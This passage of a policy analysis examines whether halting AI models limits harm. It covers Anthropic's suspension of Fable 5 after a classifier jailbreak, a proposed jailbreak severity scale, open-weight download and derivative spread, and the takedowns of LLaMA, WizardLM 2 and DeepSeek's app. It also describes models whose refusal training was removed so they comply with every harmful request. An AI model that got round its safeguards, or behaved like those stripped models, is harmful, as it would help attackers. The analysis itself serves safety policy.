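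In its defence, Anthropic ran the tasks from the bypass on less capable models and found that several, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit that was demonstrated. If this is right, the suspension would have prevented almost none of the harm that Amazon's report demonstrated, because an attacker who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could have got the same results the next morning from Kimi K2.7, which nobody could switch off.

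Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. The tests also measure only what Amazon's researchers extracted, and someone who kept working on the technique might have extracted more. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any ability unique to Mythos and worked only at the edge of what the classifiers block. The company had set the classifiers to refuse many requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak would yield only harmless material.

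The government and Anthropic were therefore partly judging different things. Officials worried about what the underlying model could do if its protections failed completely, while Anthropic assessed what one failure had revealed. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about Amazon's report. The British results give more support to the officials' broader worry, although Anthropic says nobody had found a universal jailbreak by the end of June.

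A halt can also give a developer time to fix the problem. In less than three weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. During that time, nobody could use the technique on Fable 5 or try to develop it into something worse. This was a benefit, but its size is uncertain because it depends on whether someone would otherwise have found a more dangerous bypass in those 18 days. Security experts had told the Financial Times that a fix would take weeks and that new jailbreaks might still appear afterwards.

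Anthropic might have gained most of that time without a shutdown. Fable 5 now sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so the company could perhaps have sent everything that resembled security work there while it trained the new classifier. People using Fable 5 for contracts or spreadsheets would have kept it. But jailbreaks work by disguising requests so that classifiers don't block them, and disguised requests might also have passed a stricter filter. Officials would also have had to rely on the kind of protection they had just seen fail.

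### Anthropic's proposed severity criteria

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Developers and governments across the industry have the same problem, so Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its first proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
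|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak speeds up even experts significantly |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

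The first two criteria describe how much an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause real damage. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on capability gain and breadth. Its discoverability is more debatable, because Amazon's experts found it within days of the launch, and if the government's suspicion about a Chinese-linked group was correct, at least one other team had also found it.

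If a jailbreak is rated by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, the same jailbreak is rated less serious as rival models improve. That is sensible for deciding whether to halt one model, but it could also justify leaving every model in service as they all become more capable. A developer judging its own product would also have a reason to choose capable models for the comparison.

In the proposal, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, as soon as it confirms their severity. It is setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it has opened a programme through which outside researchers can submit reports. It has not proposed a score at which a developer should take a model offline or a government should order it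 to. The criteria also don't cover how many people have the model or what they would lose without it, so two officials could agree on a jailbreak's score and still disagree about whether to halt the model.

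## Downloads and derivatives in the first weeks: DeepSeek R1, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss

Anthropic could cut off every user of Fable 5 in an evening, but the developer of an open-weight model can't cut off people who have already downloaded it. How much a halt can still achieve therefore depends on how many copies people have made and what they have built from them. Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, because it shows a running download count for each model.

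### DeepSeek R1's first two weeks

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. DeepSeek published eight models that day: R1, an experimental version called R1-Zero, and six much smaller "distilled" models. It made the distilled models by training existing Qwen models from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta on answers that R1 had generated.

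A week after DeepSeek released R1, Florent Daudens, who worked at Hugging Face, counted 540,000 downloads of the eight original models. Other people had already built more than 550 new models from them, and those had been downloaded 2.5 million times.

The 2.5 million figure covers only the derivatives, although the post calls it "total downloads". Daudens also describes it as nearly five times the originals' number, which is correct only if the originals are excluded. The next day Daudens reported 4 million downloads in all, 30% more than the day before, so the first-week total including the originals was about 3 million.

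About a day later, fdaudens posted a figure of more than 5 million downloads. In another post on 2 February, fdaudens gave separate figures for originals and derivatives.

| Date in 2025 | Downloads of DeepSeek's originals | Number of derivatives | Downloads of derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 27 January | 540,000 | 550 | 2.5 million |
| About 28 January | 800,000 | 600 | 3.2 million |
| About 29 January | 1 million | 700 | 4 million |
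| 2 February | 2 million | 800 | 6 million |

These are round numbers from social media posts, and the middle two rows may include some older DeepSeek models, but they show that total downloads more than doubled in the six days after the first count. About 80 new derivatives appeared each day in the first week and about 40 a day in the second. A government that took a week to decide on a halt would have faced hundreds of derivatives, all made outside DeepSeek.

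Many of the downloads were of models derived from R1 rather than R1 itself. The most popular derivative was a compressed copy of the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, a Qwen model that was trained on R1's answers and was weaker than R1. A volunteer called bartowski uploaded the copy, and it had a million downloads in the first week, 40% of the total for all derivatives. A later version of DeepSeek's page on Hugging Face shows that DeepSeek's own upload of the distilled model was also downloaded more than R1, with 2.47 million downloads compared with 1.21 million.

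The figure of 3 million would greatly overstate the spread of a dangerous ability if only the full-size R1 had it, but would be a better guide if the distilled models had picked it up too. Anyone considering a halt would have to test the smaller models distilled from a model as well as the model itself, and a week is not long to test eight originals and 550 derivatives.

### Why compressed versions dominated

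A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it at a useful speed. Developers typically store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes, more than any gaming computer's graphics card can hold. Quantising the model to about four bits per parameter reduces it to 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Daudens gave the same explanation for the popularity of quantised versions, adding that people wanted models that ran faster and used less energy.

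The full R1 needs roughly 670 gigabytes at the eight bits per parameter that DeepSeek used. Volunteers soon compressed it. Jasondells, a commenter on a programmers' forum, discussed a version at 1.58 bits per parameter that was 80% smaller. It could run on a home computer, but so slowly that Jasondells doubted most people would bother, and it sometimes repeated the same word endlessly. It produced 140 tokens a second on two H100s, data-centre processors that anyone can rent by the hour. Compression therefore made the full model usable for people with modest budgets, but not for everyone with a laptop.

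Volunteers do most of this work. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a report by the website, people had made 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers, by August 2026. Alibaba's Qwen team had published only 54 of them. Hugging Face's spring survey of open-source AI (2026) found that developers unaffiliated with a company or university accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Many of them specialise in compressing and redistributing other people's models.

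Developers have also begun to publish compressed versions themselves. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) counts 1.14 million downloads in 30 days for Ornith, a programming model, and another 1.79 million for its official GGUF files. For GLM-5, a very large model that Z.AI released in early 2026, nearly all downloads seem to have gone to a compressed version, so the count on the original model's page would miss almost all of its spread. Lambert and Brand recorded 8.1 million downloads for all official versions of GLM-5 90 days after release, and 7.9 million for the eight-bit version alone on 23 May 2026.

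Compression is also improving, so a model's large size does less and less to limit its spread. The release report describes a model called Bonsai that keeps about 90% of its measured ability when compressed to just over one bit per parameter. At that level of compression, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up the space that an 8-billion-parameter model used to need.

### What Hugging Face counts as a download

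According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the website counts a download each time its servers receive a request for a particular file, by default config.json, a small text file that describes how the model is built. Requests that only check whether the file has changed also count, so someone who loads the model each morning can add a download a day without copying the weights again. For GGUF models, the website counts each compressed file, so copying a whole collection adds one download per file.

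Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* confirms that the figures count repeated downloads by the same user separately. Software causes many of the repeats. A company's test system, for example, might reinstall everything and download the model again whenever a programmer changes the code. The most extreme example is probably all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model from before ChatGPT that helps search tools compare texts. According to The AI Wire, it had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, or more than 7 million a day. A model that old can't have gained 7 million new users every day.

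Lambert and Brand warn that automated requests inflate the download counts of small models most. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, mentions abnormal spikes of more than 10 million downloads for single models such as Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Lambert and Brand filtered such spikes from their data up to July 2025 but not from later data, which include all the figures for Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss.

Other copies never appear in the count. A bank can download a model once and install it on a thousand of its own servers, and a cloud company can do the same and serve the model to every customer. Lambert and Brand give the example of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, whose use on OpenRouter rose quickly with no comparable rise in downloads. The counter also misses any program that fetches the weights without the small text file, according to the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still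 showing zero*.

People can also get models from websites other than Hugging Face, especially ModelScope, which Alibaba runs in China. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a reprint of a China Daily story, gives 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on Hugging Face in 2026 and more than 3 billion on all platforms. The difference is not a reliable measure of downloads from other platforms, because the sources disagree about the period the 3 billion covers. CCPIT presents it as a cumulative total, while Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, says that Qwen reached it in six months.

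Even Hugging Face's official download counter can be wrong. In June 2026 a programmer noticed that several models' all-time totals were falling, which should be impossible. *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) records that Qwen3.5-4B's total fell from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days, and that the total for DeepSeek's V4-Pro fell by about 10%. A Hugging Face employee replied that the team knew about the issue and was working on it.

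These problems make it nearly impossible to convert downloads into users. A model with a million downloads might have 50,000 users or 5 million. Developers can learn more by buying Hugging Face's logs of individual requests, which give a country and a scrambled identifier for each downloader. A developer that discovered a dangerous flaw could use these logs to estimate how many separate people had the model and where they were, but couldn't use them to warn those people, because nobody can turn the identifiers back into names.

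### The Relative Adoption Metric

Even imperfect counts can show whether one model is spreading faster than another. A direct comparison is misleading, though, because small models are cheaper to run and often have ten to 50 times as many downloads as the largest. Lambert and Brand therefore compare each model with others of similar size at the same age. Their Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, is

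RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

where D is the number of downloads that model m has accumulated t days after release, and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest figure at the same age among the leading models in its size class b. A score above 1 means that the model is ahead of the tenth-placed one. There are seven size classes, from under 1 billion parameters to over 250 billion, and Lambert and Brand calculate scores at fixed ages from seven days to a year.

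They use the tenth-highest figure because an average would depend too much on a few extreme models. Among models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, the leader had 207 million downloads in May 2026 and the tenth had 39 million. They also never let the threshold fall as models age. The tenth-highest figure can be lower at 90 days than at 60 because fewer models are old enough to count, and in that case they keep the 60-day figure.

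Qwen3.5-4B, for example, is a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family of early 2026. After a week it had 166,000 downloads against a threshold of 24,000 for its class, and dividing the first by the second gives a score of about 7. After 60 days it had 6.3 million downloads against a threshold of 1.5 million, for a score of about 4. Its relative lead over the tenth model had shrunk, although its own downloads had risen 38-fold.

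The table gives downloads, with RAM scores in brackets, for Qwen3.5-4B, GLM-5 and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025.

| Days since release | Qwen3.5-4B | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 166,000 (7.0) | 429,000 (19.2) | 362,000 (5.9) |
| 14 | 751,000 (8.9) | 788,000 (10.2) | 759,000 (6.8) |
| 30 | 2.4 million (4.8) | 2.7 million (13.1) | 4.4 million (20.2) |
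| 60 | 6.3 million (4.1) | 6.5 million (13.7) | 6.6 million (9.1) |
| 90 | | 10.3 million (21.7) | 8.1 million (7.4) |
| 180 | | 21.5 million (20.3) | |

After 60 days, the three models had almost the same number of downloads. Their RAM scores differ widely because 6.5 million downloads is common for a small model and very rare for one with 120 billion parameters. RAM is useful for spotting a surprising success, but the plain number of downloads is a better guide to how many copies exist. The carried-forward threshold can also distort the score. The score for gpt-oss-120b rose from 13.7 to 21.7 between days 60 and 90 while the threshold stayed flat at about 475,000.

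Most downloads came after the first week. By the end of that week, Qwen3.5-4B had under 3% of its two-month total, GLM-5 had 5.5% and gpt-oss-120b had 6.6%. Qwen3.5-4B's daily downloads rose from about 24,000 in the first week to 130,000 in the second month. In June, when the model was about three months old, the faulty counter showed 19.7 million downloads, and the first week made up less than 1% of that total.

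Lambert and Brand tracked four sizes of Qwen3.5, which together had 1.4 million downloads one week after each was released and 26.4 million after 60 days. The total matters if a flaw comes from training data or methods that all four sizes share, because a halt would then have to cover the whole family.

Judging by these figures, a halt after a week could prevent more than nine-tenths of a model's spread. This is an upper limit because it assumes that nobody who already had the weights would upload them elsewhere, and after 166,000 downloads many people could. Many later downloads are also repeat requests from software that already uses the model, so preventing them would not keep the model from anyone new. From its third week to its sixth month, gpt-oss-120b gained a steady 120,000 to 130,000 downloads a day. Automated requests would produce that pattern, but a constant flow of new users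 could too.

Who downloads a model first also matters. A professional hacking team that follows new releases is likely to have the weights on the first day, when there are still few downloads. If the danger comes mainly from such teams, a halt may stop being effective within hours, regardless of the other 97% of downloads. The slow start is more reassuring for faults that harm ordinary users, such as bad medical advice from an app, because the app's developer needs time to adopt the model.

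### How well the first week predicts the rest

First-week figures would be a poor guide for a regulator with limited staff that wants to investigate the fastest-spreading models first. After a week, M2.1, from the Chinese developer MiniMax, had 93,000 downloads and a RAM score of 4.2, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had 100,000 downloads and a score of 1.6. After 90 days, M2.1 had 372,000 downloads and Kimi K2.5 had 10.4 million, 28 times as many.

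DeepSeek V3.2 started even more slowly. It had 25,000 downloads after a week and 648,000 after 90 days, and stayed well below the tenth-placed model in its class throughout that time. But by 23 May 2026, less than six months after its release, it had 16 million. Either many people adopted it late or a few automated systems began to fetch it constantly, and the totals don't show which.

Scores from different dates are also hard to compare, because Lambert and Brand update the thresholds each quarter. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* gives GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in September 2026, a score of 3.4 at seven days, compared with 5.9 for GLM-5. GLM-5.3 scored lower even though it had about 410,000 downloads at roughly that age, more than GLM-5 had, because its rivals had also become more popular.

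These patterns conflict somewhat with Hugging Face's spring survey, which reports that engagement with open models peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. The survey's figure covers many ordinary models, whereas Lambert and Brand chose notable ones. Engagement may also measure something different from downloads, since people can stop discussing a model while their software keeps downloading it, so a model could be spreading faster than ever after it has left the news.

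Later downloads are easier to predict by the end of the first month, but predictions are still unreliable. Extending a straight line through gpt-oss-120b's downloads on days 14 and 30 gives 20.6 million downloads at 180 days, within 5% of the actual figure. The same method gives a figure 13% too low for Qwen3.5-4B at 60 days. For GLM-5, whose downloads surged in the third and fourth weeks and then slowed, it gives 18 million at 90 days, more than twice the actual number.

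### A forecasting formula and its prediction for R1

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tried a more ambitious method. They borrowed a formula that other researchers had developed to predict how often scientists would cite a paper. A new paper attracts a burst of citations that later fades, and Bhandari and colleagues expected people to build on a new AI model in a similar way. Their formula for the number of fine-tuned versions of a model, meaning versions that somebody has trained further, is

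c(t) = m × (exp(λ × Φ(x)) − 1), with x = (ln t − μ) / σ

Here t is the time since release in months, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The other symbols are:

- λ, the model's relative fitness, or how attractive it is compared with others. It sets the final total, which is m × (exp(λ) − 1).
- μ, its immediacy, which sets how soon growth comes. The exponent reaches half its final value when ln t equals μ.
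- σ, its longevity. A higher value spreads the growth over a longer time.
- m, a scaling constant. The citation researchers set it to 30, a typical number of references in a paper, and Bhandari and colleagues set it to 1.

For example, in a hypothetical model with λ = 8, σ = 1 and μ = 1.1, the exponent in the formula reaches half its final value at three months. The model would have two fine-tuned versions after one month, about 54 after three months, about 1,500 after a year and nearly 3,000 in the end. A forecaster working at one month would have to predict a total in the thousands from two fine-tuned versions.

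Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the formula fits most models well, but in their results it gives no usable long-term forecast for 20 of the 50 models with the most fine-tuned versions. The fitting procedure failed for ten of them, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. These ten were the newest models on the list, all released between July and September 2024, so they had the least data. Another ten received fitness values above 30,000, which imply final totals far larger than the number of atoms in the universe, although curves with such values may still fit past data closely.

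They also applied the formula to downloads, but acknowledge that it fits many models less well there, partly because their records began in September 2024, after most of the models had come out. R1 came out later, so they could track it from its release. They used its first 20 days of downloads to predict that it would reach 1.3 billion within 75 days of release, or by early April 2025.

Lambert and Brand counted 24.8 million downloads of R1 by 23 May 2026, 16 months after its release. Their count and the forecast measure nearly the same thing, cumulative downloads from DeepSeek's own R1 page on Hugging Face, excluding the distilled models and other people's derivatives. One difference is that Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from the data up to July 2025, so their count may be somewhat low. But the filter would have had to remove 98% of R1's downloads for the forecast to be correct.

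Other figures rule that out. The forecast required R1 alone to average 17 million downloads a day, while the whole Qwen family, the most popular on Hugging Face, averaged about 9 million a day in 2026. All the models that Lambert and Brand tracked had a combined 339 million downloads by March 2025, about a quarter of what the formula predicted for R1 a month later. The forecast was therefore at least 50 times too high, and probably much more, since the 24.8 million includes another 13 months of downloads.

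The error is so large partly because fitness appears in an exponent, where a small mistake greatly changes the result. With m = 1, reaching 1.3 billion downloads requires an exponent of about 21, while an exponent of 17 gives 24 million. An error of less than a quarter in the exponent therefore changes the forecast by a factor of about 50. In the first weeks, when downloads are rising steeply, the data fit both values almost equally well.

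The straight line is safer for deciding on a halt because its errors are at least manageable. An official who believed the formula in February 2025 would have expected R1's downloads to exceed the number of office workers in the world, and might reasonably have decided that it was already too late to act.

### How fast derivatives accumulate

According to its *Hub documentation*, Hugging Face relies on uploaders to name a new model's parent in a field called base_model. The site then classifies the new model as a fine-tuned version, an adapter (a small file of changes loaded alongside the original), a merge of several models, or a quantised version.

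Uploaders can leave the field blank. Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer* found a named parent for only 38% of models when the website had about 887,000. The other 62% presumably include many originals with no parent to name, as well as derivatives whose uploaders left the field blank. Someone who has removed a model's safeguards and wants to avoid attention has a good reason not to name the original.

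Derivatives have derivatives of their own. The popular 32-billion-parameter version of R1 was a compressed copy of a distilled model that DeepSeek had made from one of Alibaba's. Finding everything that descends from R1 would mean following several such steps, and an uploader who didn't list a model's parent would break the chain.

The number of derivatives depends heavily on the definition. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports 113,000 models that name a Qwen model as their parent and over 200,000 that mention Qwen in their tags. By August 2026 the number naming a Qwen parent had reached 151,448, according to Constellation Research, which quotes a later Hugging Face report, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. Lambert and Brand use a narrower definition than any of these, leaving out GGUF copies and models with five or fewer downloads. This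 avoids clutter, but the GGUF rule would also exclude the most popular derivative of R1.

According to the August report, users uploaded roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026. This rate is consistent with the totals. Over seven months it adds about 38,000 to 45,000 models, which implies that about 107,000 to 113,000 of the 151,448 already existed at the start of the year.

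This rate covers the more than 460 models that Alibaba has released over several years, so it can't be compared directly with R1's 80 a day, which came from a single launch. It also barely changed when new Qwen models came out. People evidently build on Qwen routinely, as they do with other standard software. Halting the whole family two weeks later would have added 2,500 to 2,900 derivatives to the existing stock of about 150,000, an increase of less than 2%. As with ChatGPT in 2026, further growth hardly affects what a halt can do.

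A model's size influences how many derivatives it gets. DeepSeek had only about 6,000, compared with 113,000 for Qwen in the same count. DeepSeek's best-known models are so large that few people can afford to train them further, whereas a student can adapt a small Qwen model on one graphics card. DeepSeek's models reach people mainly through companies that host them. A flaw in a small model is therefore more likely to end up in thousands of separately named files than a flaw in a giant one, which will mostly stay in a few files on many companies' servers.

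Most derivatives have hardly any users. Hugging Face's spring survey found that about half of all models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads, and The AI Wire's summary of the August report puts the share at 86%. Bhandari and colleagues found a similar concentration among the original models, with 80% of all fine-tuned versions coming from 52 of the 4,121 models they examined. An investigator could therefore cover most ordinary use of a flawed model by checking its few most popular descendants. This would help much less against deliberate misuse, because an attacker may seek out a version without safeguards even if it has only 40 downloads.

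## Attempts to withdraw or block open-weight models: LLaMA, WizardLM 2 and DeepSeek

A developer can delete an open-weight model from its own page in minutes and ask other websites to delete their copies. Meta tried to get copies of LLaMA removed in 2023 after someone leaked it. Microsoft deleted WizardLM 2 in 2024, hours after publishing it. Both models are far out of date, but people still copy and share weights in the same ways. In 2025, Italy and South Korea acted against DeepSeek's app but not its weights.

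| Case | Time from release or leak to action | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, leaked on 3 March 2023 | 17 days, to a takedown notice of 20 March | File-sharing copies of the weights |
| WizardLM 2, released in April 2024 | A few hours, to deletion by Microsoft | Copies that others had uploaded again |
| DeepSeek's app in Italy | 10 days from R1's release, to an order of 30 January 2025 | The weights |
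| DeepSeek's app in South Korea | 26 days from R1's release, to a suspension on 15 February 2025 | The weights, the website and apps already installed |

### Meta's takedown requests for LLaMA

LLaMA was a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion parameters. In one comparison, it beat OpenAI's older GPT-3 on all 20 tasks. On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. A week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan.

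The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from each other's computers. BitTorrent has no central server from which Meta could have had the file deleted, and anyone who finishes the download can keep sharing it. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to get through several such "torrents", and that somebody had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page.

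Users also put LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. In *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, a contractor acting for Meta asked GitHub to remove one project on copyright grounds. The contractor stated that all or most of the project's forks, which are linked copies made by users, also infringed Meta's copyright. GitHub therefore applied the notice to the whole network of 403 projects, and had published the notice by the following evening.

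The 403 copies may have been of a download tool rather than the weights, since Meta complained about both hosting LLaMA and helping people download it. Still, the website took them all down within about a day of receiving one email, so a website that cooperates can act quickly. The takedown did not affect the torrents.

Copyright is a weak basis for an emergency halt. Lawyers dispute whether it protects weights, and a developer that publishes weights under an open licence has already given everyone permission to copy them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence. That licence lets anyone redistribute the model, so Z.AI could not send GitHub a takedown notice like Meta's if it changed its mind.

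Meta did not claim in its notice that LLaMA was dangerous, and by July 2023 it was itself publishing the weights of LLaMA's successor. The leak is therefore better evidence of how copies spread than of how much harm they do.

### Microsoft's deletion of WizardLM 2

Microsoft acted much faster a year later. Its researchers released WizardLM 2 in April 2024 and described it as one of the most powerful open models so far. They deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* that several people had by then downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, and concluded that nobody could now remove it from the internet.

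Microsoft probably could not have withdrawn WizardLM 2 much faster. The missed test was easy to confirm and the researchers could delete their own page, so Microsoft did not have to detect misuse, weigh conflicting evidence or wait for a government. OpenAI, by comparison, needed about two days just to detect the fault in GPT-4o.

People can make many copies of a model in a few hours. A popular small model such as Qwen3.5-4B gets about 1,000 downloads an hour in its first week, and only one person has to upload it again to make it available. The deletion may also have prompted some people to save a model they would otherwise have ignored.

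Nobody had shown that WizardLM 2 was dangerous, so the surviving copies may have done little harm. If the model had been dangerous, the people who re-uploaded it might have hesitated, and Hugging Face would have had a stronger reason to delete their copies. But neither of these would have stopped someone who wanted the model because it was dangerous.

### The blocks on DeepSeek's app

Millions of people used DeepSeek's models through the company's app and website, which sent their conversations to DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025, eight days after R1's release, Italy's Garante (2025) asked the two companies behind the service, among other things, what information they had used to train the system, and gave them 20 days to answer.

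DeepSeek replied within two days. According to the Garante's press release *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the companies said that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The regulator called this reply entirely unsatisfactory and restricted their use of Italian users' data the same day, with immediate effect. OpenAI had negotiated a return to Italy within four weeks in 2023, but a company that says it does not operate in a country has less reason to negotiate.

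South Korea's data protection commission had more success with persuasion. It recommended that DeepSeek suspend its app while bringing it into line with Korean privacy law, and DeepSeek agreed, according to Fortune (2025). The app became unavailable in Korean app stores at 6 p.m. on Saturday 15 February. The Korea Times (2025) reports that the commission believed this was the first time DeepSeek had voluntarily suspended its service.

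The commission said it had restricted only new downloads, and it urged existing users not to enter personal information, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*. Installed apps kept working, and anyone could still use the service in a browser, according to Silicon UK's *South Korea Suspends DeepSeek From App Stores*.

Stopping new downloads protects people who haven't installed an app, but by February many Koreans who wanted to try DeepSeek had presumably installed it. The suspension also could not undo earlier transfers of user data. Lee and Yim (2025) report in *South Korea says DeepSeek transferred user data, prompts without consent* that the commission later found DeepSeek had passed on users' information and prompts without permission while the app was still in the stores.

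Neither country restricted the weights, which makes sense for a privacy complaint. A Korean hospital that runs R1 on its own server sends nothing to DeepSeek, so moving from the app to a downloaded copy would have removed the harm that worried both regulators. Because neither government tried to suppress the weights, the two blocks are weak evidence about whether a government could do so.

### Why one surviving copy is enough

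A copy of a model works as well as the original and costs almost nothing to make. If websites delete 399 of 400 public copies, everyone who wants the model can still download it from the last one, and any of them can upload it again.

If a developer has a 99% chance of getting each copy removed, independently of the others, the chance of removing all n copies is 0.99ⁿ, which is 95% for five copies and less than 2% for 400. The first few hundred downloads therefore greatly reduce the chance of a complete recall, while later ones hardly change it because it is already close to zero.

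The real odds are worse than this, because some copies are much harder to remove than others. GitHub will usually comply with a valid notice, but someone who saved the weights on a disk at home may not, and the developer won't know about that copy until it appears online.

A saved copy of a withdrawn model is useful to other people only if they can find it and trust it. Casper and colleagues warn that when many parties modify and redistribute a model, any of them can introduce harmful behaviour, including a backdoor, a hidden fault that a particular input triggers. Anyone who downloads a withdrawn model from a stranger takes that risk, unless they can compare the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with one recorded from the original. Criminals face the same risk and have good reason to distrust files that other criminals share.

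### How much harder removal makes a model to use

Removing a model from the main websites can reduce its use even if copies survive. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* argues that stopping downloads slows the spread. It adds that developers can make a dangerous model fall out of use faster by replacing it with a safer version. The safer version should satisfy app developers who just want a good model, but not someone who wants the dangerous ability.

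The institute does not estimate how much the spread slows, and nobody seems to have measured how many people used LLaMA or WizardLM 2 before and after the takedowns. The cost of running a model without help gives a rough idea of the slowdown.

The smallest LLaMA model takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or 3.5 gigabytes when compressed to four bits, so it runs on a laptop. If the main websites deleted it, a determined user might have to search for an hour to find a copy.

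Moonshot's Kimi K3, by contrast, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast. Downloading it over a home connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 35 hours. It would fit on an ordinary two-terabyte disk, so plenty of people could preserve K3 for others without being able to run it. Holding it in memory takes at least 20 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each. At $3 an hour each, renting 20 would cost $60 an hour, or about $1,400 a day.

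Most users of very large models never see such a bill, because hosting companies share the machines among many customers and charge each for the tokens used. If every hosting company dropped K3, a small-time fraudster who had been paying per token would have to rent 20 processors and get them working together. That would probably put off most casual users. A ransomware gang could easily afford it but would still have to rent the machines from somebody, and O'Brien and colleagues argue that cloud companies could detect a harmful model on their hardware and shut it off.

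The barrier depends on nearly all of these companies cooperating. A single host in a country that ignored the halt could offer K3 to anyone with an account, and its customers would not need the hardware or skill to run the model themselves. Removal is therefore most effective against unskilled users of very large models and least effective against anyone who wants a small one.

### Versions without safeguards

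A halt on an open-weight model must also cover versions that other people have modified. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo that training. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report from the end of May 2026, counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face altered this way, up from about 600 in 2024.

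Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 for July. That count covers a wider range of labels, so the two figures don't show how much the number grew. Both counts omit modified models that their uploaders did not label.

The totals are weak evidence of danger, because removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never had. Models modified this way also have legitimate uses, such as security research and police simulations of possible attacks, according to Michigan Public.

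The danger is greater when the original model is more capable. In September 2026 Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and found that it wrote working attacks on known web browser flaws in 12% of attempts. With its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request in separate tests, Stokel-Walker reports. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Z.AI, and sells closed models, so it stands to benefit from such results, but outsiders can repeat the tests because the weights are public.

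### Removals and delays in 2026

No developer appears to have recalled a major open-weight model in 2026. The closest case was in early October, when Hugging Face took down a modified version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had openly marketed for hacking. The original model's weights had been public for about a month by then.

Close substitutes remained available after the removal. In November, Stokel-Walker found another modified GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, and similar models from other people that were also marketed for attacks. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but they may not cover a model that has merely stopped refusing requests. The company did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

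Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this was not the same as offering such models to everyone. A stricter policy would therefore mainly affect people without the skill or patience to make their own, and some of them would find other sources. According to Michigan Public, the developer of one popular tool for removing safeguards is already working to keep it available if platforms delete the models.

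Z.AI's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, higher than Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). To reduce the danger before it published the weights, Z.AI announced on 14 August that it would hold them back for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments.

The company also filtered risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that critics say such protections become harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model. The filters and monitoring run outside the model, so a user with the weights can leave them out. Anthropic's tests suggest that the training to refuse did not last either.

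The delay did at least give defenders two weeks to look for flaws before everyone had the model.

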